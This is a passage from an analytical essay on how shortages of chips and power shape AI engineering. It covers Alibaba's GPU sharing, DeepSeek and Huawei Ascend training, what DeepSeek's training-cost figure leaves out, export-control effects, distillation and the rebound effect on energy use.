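The company would still need almost one GPU for every two models, even though only 3.7 requests arrive per second.

Aegaeon, the system that Xiang and colleagues built at Alibaba and Peking University, can switch models in the middle of an answer. Alibaba allows 100 milliseconds between tokens, and a GPU usually takes much less, so it can generate some tokens early. It then pauses the answer, moves the answer's cache to the server's main memory and loads another model, while the user receives the tokens already generated. Switching could take tens of seconds with ordinary software, and Aegaeon does it in less than one second.

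In a test with 16 H800 GPUs, Aegaeon served up to 70 models. Xiang and colleagues describe this as seven models per GPU, but they count only the ten GPUs that generated the answers. The other six processed users' prompts, and including them lowers the figure to 4.4 models per GPU.

In the best-known result, Alibaba cut the number of H20 GPUs serving 47 models in its own service from 1,192 to 213. The 82% saving applies only to those models, most of them little used, and not to Alibaba's GPUs overall. Nineteen of the models need four GPUs each and the other 28 need one, so a single copy of every model would fit on 104 GPUs. Alibaba originally had more than eleven times that many, presumably to handle bursts of requests and breakdowns. Much of the saving must therefore come from letting the models share their spare GPUs, rather than from putting many models on each one.

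If Alibaba could cut the number of GPUs reserved for all its rarely used models by 82%, it would free about 4,400, or 15% of its fleet. That is still a lot for a company that can't easily buy more. Alibaba Cloud confirms it has put the system's core technologies into service. Average utilisation, previously between 13% and 34%, rose to 48%, with no noticeable delays during a 70-hour period.

Sharing works less well when customers want very quick answers. With a limit of 2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon did no better than a simpler system that keeps two models on each GPU. Sharing also does little for a company like DeepSeek, which offers few models and keeps its GPUs busy with them.

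### Training on Huawei's chips

All these methods get more from the accelerators a developer already has. A Chinese developer that needs more accelerators will increasingly have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, which are harder to keep fully in use during training.

| Training job | Accelerators | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 39–44% |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, baseline | about 4,000 Ascends | 18.9% |
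| Pangu Ultra MoE, improved | about 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| Further training of V4-Pro, published software | Ascend 910Cs | 11.7% |
| Further training of V4-Pro, rewritten software | Ascend 910Cs | 34.2% |

The range for V3 comes from two ways of counting the calculations in attention. V3's use of 8-bit arithmetic also raises its figures, because DeepSeek measured them against the chip's 16-bit speed.

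Huawei's engineers improved utilisation partly by fitting the model to the chip. Before training the model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), they searched for a model shape that Ascend chips could run efficiently. The improved version processed 1.46 million tokens per second, up from 0.61 million, because it used 50% more chips and each chip did 1.6 times as much work.

*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller Huawei model whose experts are divided into groups on different devices. Every token uses the same number of experts from each group, which reduced the imbalance in work between devices by more than half. DeepSeek's rule for V3 was nearly the opposite, keeping each token on a few servers to save network traffic. Both rules restrict the model's choice of experts to suit the hardware, so a developer who changes chips may have to change the model too.

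Other developers have found Ascends hard to train on. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Ascends, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Huawei had by then trained Pangu Ultra MoE on thousands of Ascends, so the chips could be used to train a large model. But Huawei had designed that model for its own chips and employed the people who wrote the chips' software.

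The situation had improved by mid-2026. The Shenzhen government announced that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had been enough to further train all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, probably describes the same project. With the published software, the chips spent 52% of their time on communication. The engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips, moved some work to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest parts of the code, and utilisation nearly tripled.

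A 910C has about 80% of the H800's arithmetic speed, so at 34% utilisation it does roughly two-thirds as much work as an H800 did when training V3. Matching DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 3,100 of the 910Cs. Zhao and colleagues warn that the risk of a breakdown rises with the number of chips, and one broken chip can stop the whole run.

The Shenzhen project also doesn't show that Ascend chips can train a frontier model from scratch. Further training on specialised material takes far less computing than the initial training, which for V4-Pro covered 33 trillion tokens. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) concludes that Chinese chips have succeeded at inference but still struggle with training.

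DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950, a successor to the 910C. Reports of the plan rely on unnamed industry sources, and DeepSeek could return to Nvidia again if training fails.

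### The cost of moving software to another chip

Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. To use another company's chips, they have to rewrite and retune its kernels, the parts that do the heavy calculations. Liu Dingding, a commentator quoted in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), thinks Huawei's chips gained users slowly because adapting software to them took a long time and brought little return at first.

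In the Shenzhen project, 1,000 Ascends running the rewritten software did work that would have taken 2,930 with the published version. At Epoch AI's estimate of $20,000 per chip, the additional 1,930 chips would cost about $39 million, enough to pay 190 engineers $200,000 each for a year. The rewrite is worth more if the chips aren't for sale. For a company with 50 Ascends, the same improvement is worth only about $2 million, so small developers depend on others to publish their code.

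DeepSeek has started to do this. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six of its software tools, including those for matrix multiplication and communication between chips, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026). In December it also published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips for its customers (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, TechNode, 2026). Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade, because DeepSeek can't buy all the computing it needs and Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to show that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly 2027.

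One of the six tools is TileLang, a programming language in which engineers describe a kernel in general terms and a compiler produces the code for a particular chip. DeepSeek used it to write most of the kernels for V4. TileLang reduces the rewriting needed to move a kernel to another chip but can't eliminate it, because a design that suits one chip may work badly on another.

V4's sparse attention, which DeepSeek developed to save computing, is an example. It needs much less arithmetic, but the GPU or Ascend has to collect small pieces of data from all over its memory. In the Shenzhen tests, the parts of the Ascend that do this arithmetic were busy only about 10% of the time during sparse attention, while the large matrix multiplications kept their part of the chip more than 90% busy. Sparse attention took up about a quarter of all calculation time, more than the ordinary matrix multiplications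 and the experts combined, which made it one of the biggest bottlenecks on the chips DeepSeek is supposed to use next.

Only some of Huawei's chips and memory stacks meet the full specification, so it sells the Ascend 950PR in several versions with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. This wastes fewer chips when supply is scarce, but it adds to the engineering work because a kernel tuned for one version may run slowly on another.

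The Shenzhen engineers automated part of this work with AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites kernels and uses a mathematical solver to decide how to divide each calculation into pieces that fit the chip's memory. If such agents keep improving, developers will need fewer engineers to move to another chip, and Nvidia will lose some of the advantage CUDA gives it.

### What DeepSeek's training-cost figure leaves out

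V3 became famous partly for its low reported training cost. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 put it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Many people took this to be the full cost of developing the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. Others suspected that DeepSeek had hidden most of its costs.

The published figure is credible for what it covers. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 GPUs processed 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the main part of V3's training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, would have taken 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. That is close to the published figure, which also includes some shorter training stages.

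The training cost given in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report covers only one run and, as the report states, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also treats the GPUs as rented. Buying 2,048 of them at the H100's release price of $34,000 each would have cost about $70 million. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware since it was founded, but that total covers several years and many models, not just V3.

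The excluded research took a lot of computing. DeepSeek tests each new technique on small models, then on larger ones, before it commits to a single full run. For the larger test of 8-bit training, it trained a model with 230 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion tokens twice, once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers. Together, the two runs took about 7–8% as many calculations as the final run. Other techniques, such as compressed attention and the routing rule, needed their own test runs, as did the failed experiments. A competitor that copies V3's published design can skip most of this work, but developing the next design would cost more than $5.6 million.

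A shortage of accelerators harms research most, because every GPU used for an experiment is unavailable for training or for customers. Zhao and colleagues say testing each technique separately on a full-size model would be far too expensive. To reduce risk, the V4 engineers kept many older components they already trusted, and they admit this made the model complicated. With more accelerators, they could have trained large versions that each left out one component, and found out which ones the model needed.

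V4's training also suffered from sudden jumps in the model's error. Going back to an earlier version of the model stopped the jumps only for a while. The engineers found that training was more stable if the model picked its experts using a slightly older copy of its parameters. This slows training by about 20%, so they switch it on only after a jump. They don't fully understand why it works.

DeepSeek has used its efficiency gains to do more training rather than to get by with fewer accelerators. V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3 and was trained on more than twice as many tokens, so its initial training took about three times as much computation. At V3's training speed, the 2,048 GPUs used for V3 would have needed more than five months.

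## How far scarcity decides where engineers should work

Meta slowed its GPUs so that it could run more of them on a fixed power supply, and DeepSeek redesigned its models because it couldn't get more GPUs. Both decisions fit what economists call induced innovation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes expensive compared with the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

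Later economists objected that a company which cuts its costs by a million dollars gains the same amount whichever input it saves, so it should look for the easiest saving. This holds only if the company can buy as much of each input as it wants. If a site has idle accelerators and no way to get more electricity, saving a megawatt lets it run hundreds more of them, while saving accelerators adds nothing. Hicks's argument is therefore strongest when a company can't get any more of the scarce input.

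### How easily one input replaces another

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* describes two forces that pull in opposite directions. The price effect encourages inventions that make better use of scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive. The market size effect favours abundant inputs, because an invention for something common has more users. Which of them wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In a simple version of Acemoglu's model, the long-run result is:

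efficiency of A ÷ efficiency of B = constant × (supply of A ÷ supply of B)^(σ − 1)

Suppose the supply of A halves. If A and B can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), inventors eventually double A's relative efficiency. If σ is 1, A's relative efficiency stays the same. If σ is 2, it falls by half, because inventors shift to improving B, which is now used more relative to A.

Accelerators and electricity can replace each other only to a limited extent. Meta could save about 10% of its power by installing 4% more GPUs and running them more slowly, but the GPUs would still need electricity. A shortage of either should therefore push engineers towards saving it.

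Nvidia's and Huawei's chips can replace each other much more easily, so the market size effect matters more. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips because Nvidia makes most of the world's accelerators, and the software then makes those chips more attractive. Beijing's limits on H200 imports work against this by enlarging the market for Chinese chips. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese government has also pushed some leading labs to optimise their models for local chips before release. In that case, engineers are responding to government instructions as well as prices.

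### One efficiency for chips and one for power

The formula for powered compute counts running accelerators. To compare engineering projects, it needs two more terms:

useful output = min(accelerators × work per accelerator, megawatts × work per megawatt)

The table applies this to the invented 100 MW site, where each accelerator needs 1.5 kW. One unit of output is what one accelerator produces before any improvement.

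| Improvement | Output with 50,000 accelerators | Output with 80,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 66,700 |
| 20% more work per megawatt | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| 20% more work per accelerator | 60,000 | 66,700 |
| 20% more of both | 60,000 | 80,000 |

The second operator has too little power to run all 80,000 of its accelerators, so making each one faster adds nothing if it draws proportionally more power. Saving power does help, but once the operator has raised work per megawatt by 20%, all 80,000 are running, and further improvement in power efficiency is worth no more to it than to the first operator.

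Cope's "Watt's Law" considers only power. Her CSIS paper supports it with a 2024 warning from ASML that energy use could limit training if the industry failed to deal with cost and power. ASML sells the machines that chipmakers need to make more efficient chips. Its warning is a reason to work on power efficiency, but it doesn't show that power is already scarcer than chips.

### What eight investments save

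| Investment | If power is short | If accelerators are short | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power limits | more output, if there are spare accelerators | less output | at once |
| Replacing old chips with newer ones | much more output | a small gain for each new chip | on delivery |
| More efficient cooling | more power for accelerators | a smaller bill | mostly at new or refitted sites |
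| On-site power | more output | nothing | after months or years |
| Sparse attention | more output | more output | with the next model |
| Sharing GPUs among models | more output | more output | when the software is ready |
| Supporting a second chip vendor | more output only if its chips do more work per watt | more output | after months or years |
| Keeping old chips running | less output, if better chips are waiting | more output | at once |

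Sharing GPUs frees up power as well as chips. Operators reserve power for every accelerator they install, so when a cloud company no longer needs a GPU for one job, it can use both the GPU and its reserved power for something else.

The value of supporting a second chip vendor depends on the vendor. An American developer short of power could gain from OpenAI's Jalapeño, which does more work per kilowatt than Nvidia's GB300. Huawei's Ascends do less work per kilowatt, so they suit a developer with electricity to spare.

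The wrong choice reduces output only in the rows for lower power limits and old chips. Both choices are easy to reverse, because an operator can raise a power limit in software and return old chips to service if it has kept them.

### Doing less computation for each token

Sparse attention helps in both columns because it reduces the work itself. For a service that generates tokens, the formula becomes:

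tokens = min(accelerators × calculations per accelerator, megawatts × calculations per megawatt) ÷ calculations per token

Halving the last term doubles the number of tokens whether chips or power is scarce, so an engineer can be confident that this work will help without knowing which will run out first.

Developers can also get this saving by using a smaller model for easy requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier labs routinely train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones. Lower-precision numbers also help. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alibaba's 8-bit and 4-bit formats can halve the memory its Qwen models need without making them worse.

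The rule fails if memory is the limit, as it may be for a model with many experts. The formula would then need a third term for memory, and reducing arithmetic would help little.

### Whether export controls made Chinese developers more efficient

If Hicks was right, the American export controls should have led Chinese developers to find ways to use fewer accelerators. Many people think they did. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* says "Scarcity fosters innovation" and calls the new training methods a direct result of the controls. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports the similar view that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, built its Mooncake software because it lacked GPUs.

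RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the argument, because American companies also constantly try to get more from a fixed amount of computing. It gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, attributed Chinese labs' focus on efficiency to export controls, weak domestic chips and a lack of capital. The lack of capital makes it harder to test the effect of chip scarcity, since a start-up with little money would economise on GPUs even if it could buy them freely.

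In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by searching the titles and abstracts of AI papers for six topics, including compression, efficient inference and memory savings. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count of matching papers from the Chinese count. The difference grew in China's favour relative to the third quarter of 2022, just before the first broad controls.

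This is weak evidence for three reasons. Jin and colleagues compare numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research, and China was publishing more AI papers of every kind, so its count could have risen without any shift towards efficiency. The topics also include AI for phones and small sensors, which has little to do with a shortage of data-centre accelerators. Finally, Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which has the full arithmetic speed of an H100, until the rules of October 2023, so the real shortage began later than Jin and colleagues assume.

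A better test is how much training computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this test to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and separates the effects of computation, release date and developer.

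In these results, ten times as much computation raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. The log-odds for DeepSeek's models are 0.282 higher than for models that small developers trained with the same computation at about the same time. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a small developer would need about 2.3 times as much (10^(0.282 ÷ 0.789)). The table gives the same calculation for the other large developers.

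| Developer | Country | Efficiency compared with small developers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 times |
| Meta | US | 4.8 times |
| Google | US | 6 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7 times |
| Anthropic | US | 9 times |
| OpenAI | US | 10 times |
| xAI | US | 13 times |
| 01.AI | China | 23 times |
| Microsoft | US | 60 times |
| Nvidia | US | 61 times |

Chinese developers are spread through the table, and DeepSeek, the usual example of scarcity leading to efficiency, has the lowest figure. The order is uncertain, though, because the estimates for DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are too imprecise to show that these companies are more efficient than small developers, and the computation behind most closed American models is itself an estimate. Including small models also makes some companies look more efficient. When Mertens and colleagues compare only large models from major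 developers, their coefficients imply that DeepSeek is about as efficient as Google and seven times as efficient as Meta, close to the tenfold advantage over Llama that DeepSeek reports. In that comparison, OpenAI is still about four times as efficient as DeepSeek.

The study leaves out reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. It can show that Chinese developers had no general lead in efficiency by early 2025, but because nearly all of its data come from after the first controls, it can't show whether they would have been less efficient without the controls.

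R1 is the strongest evidence in DeepSeek's favor. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 calculations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, took ten times as many. But DeepSeek started out knowing that this kind of model worked, which OpenAI had to discover.

### Whether American developers use the same methods

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the best argument that a shortage of accelerators might help. A company with few of them has reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing. A frontier company would lose far more if such an idea ruined one of its huge training runs, so it may prefer methods it trusts.

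But testing ideas takes a lot of computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much was needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By its estimates, researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed half of them. That is encouraging for Chinese labs, but a company with more computing power could develop the other half too.

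Some innovations also save more computing at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of these, the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all modern language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Companies with the most computing gained the most from both. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer language model, the laws that relate performance to computation, and the first reasoning models, so abundant computing evidently did not stop them from inventing.

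American developers can copy anything that DeepSeek publishes. It is hard to tell how much they have copied, because OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about how their models work. Readers can see DeepSeek's efficiency in its detailed reports, but an equally clever American method may stay secret for years.

The export controls most clearly affected the kinds of problems Chinese engineers solved. DeepSeek's rule that a token's experts must be on at most four servers made sense because Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with the controls. An American company with ordinary H100s had less reason to invent it. This supports Hicks, since engineers worked on what was scarce, but it doesn't show that Chinese engineers made more progress overall than engineers elsewhere.

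### What distillation and secrecy do to the comparison

Distillation today usually means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. It distorts comparisons of efficiency because they leave out the computation that produced the stronger model. Some American results have the same problem. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text from OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made its small Minitron models by trimming larger ones and training the trimmed versions on the originals' outputs. Distillation probably explains part of their lead in the table.

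In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They named six companies and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from American models. The same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

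The agencies' case against DeepSeek's original models is weaker than it looks. Of the twelve American models they say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, at least eight, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Those eight may have helped with later versions but can't explain the $5.6 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to V3 and R1.

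Anthropic has attributed far fewer exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek than to some other companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, lists at least 28.8 million by Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek would have got a little over one billion. Developers have used about four billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, so DeepSeek's amount could have improved particular skills but was small for training a whole model. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies.

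Distillation saves an uncertain amount of computing. Epoch AI's best guess is that it reduces the computing needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing but not close it. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives reasoning models a useful start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that developers can now use good open models as teachers. They would then need no access to Claude or GPT, and an outsider could hardly tell whose computing had gone into the result.

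Published costs also leave out other spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for slightly later periods are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai (also called Zhipu). If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its $5.6 million run implies $25 million to $58 million of computing for research and development. Comparing one company's final run with another's total budget for this computing can make the first company look four to ten times as efficient as it is.

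DeepSeek has also become less open. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the V4 report, unlike V3's, doesn't say which chips DeepSeek used for training. American officials say the company used smuggled Blackwells. If so, V4 is poor evidence of what a developer can do with weak chips, although its sparse attention saves the same amount of computation on any hardware.

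Benchmarks can't settle the matter, as SCSP acknowledges, because they don't separate a company's own progress from what it learned by distillation. But they can be used to limit estimates of how much the controls have affected progress. On Epoch AI's combined index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American models by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 when R1 appeared, and 9 by November 2025. According to Epoch AI, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023. It also thinks, with little confidence, that the gap in computing has hardly changed. If both are right, Chinese developers have become more efficient at roughly the same rate as American ones.

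### Projects that outlast the shortage

An engineer who starts a two-year project has to guess what will be scarce when it ends. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, whose main technical advantage is saving power, will arrive in large numbers in 2027, when TSMC expects wafers to be even scarcer than in 2026. That advantage could matter less if wafers, rather than power, are the main limit by then, though the chip may still be worth making because it reduces OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia.

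This uncertainty lowers the expected gain from projects that help with only one kind of shortage. Suppose a site is short of power, and each year there is a 30% chance that the shortage ends. The chance that it lasts two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A two-year project that will raise work per megawatt by 20% then has an expected gain of only about 10% when it is finished. A project that raises output by 10% under a shortage of either power or accelerators is just as good, and its value doesn't decline as the power shortage becomes less likely to continue.

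Where engineers should work also depends on whether their work will still be useful after the shortage ends. Gas generators can serve as backup once a site is connected to the grid, but software tuned for one Ascend chip may need rewriting for the next.

China's accelerator shortage depends heavily on the US and Chinese governments. If both allowed free trade in Nvidia's H200s, a company that had spent two years moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips would lose much of the benefit of that work. Still, Epoch AI expects the computing gap to narrow little over the next two to three years, so Chinese developers will probably have to use accelerators sparingly for at least that long.

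### Why efficiency may not reduce total use

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency.

At a site that is short of power, the rebound is complete. When the operator with 80,000 accelerators raises work per megawatt by 10%, it uses the power it saves to switch on idle accelerators, so it still uses all 100 MW. Its next megawatt now adds about 733 units of output instead of 667, so it has even more reason to look for power.

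Where developers can buy as much as they want, the rebound depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose engineers halve the computation per token and the price per token also halves. With a price elasticity of −0.7, a small price cut of 1% raises use by about 0.7%.

| Price elasticity | Change in tokens used | Change in total computation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +15% | −43% |
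| −0.7 | +62% | −19% |
| −1.2 | +130% | +15% |

Total computation rises only if the elasticity is more negative than −1. Saving electricity alone has much less effect on prices. If electricity is 7% of the cost of computing, halving electricity use lowers the cost by 3.5%. At an elasticity of −0.7, customers would use about 2.5% more computing, and electricity use would still fall by almost half.

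These three elasticities come from *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), which adds AI computing to a large model of the American economy and energy system. The model calculates electricity use by multiplying the amount of computation by the electricity each calculation needs. With no improvement in efficiency, AI data centres in the model use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Changing the price elasticity moves electricity demand by no more than 5%. Income has a much larger effect. If demand for AI grows by 3.5% instead of 2.5% for every 1% of economic growth, electricity use by mid-century is about 150% higher.

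Kim and colleagues conclude that prices have little influence on AI's electricity use. But they took their elasticities from studies of products such as internet services and Bitcoin, and they held efficiency fixed in their tests, which left little to lower the price of computing. The 5% result therefore doesn't show how customers would respond if better chips or models halved that price.

They also ran scenarios in which efficiency improves. When it doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity demand drops to a level they call implausibly low. This is probably because the demand for AI in their scenarios grows too slowly for the 2020s. If the economy grows by 2% a year and the income elasticity is 2.5, demand for AI rises by about 5% a year, while efficiency improves by 34%. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.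 At that rate, the electricity needed for each quarter's new chips would grow almost 1.9-fold a year even with the fast improvement in efficiency.
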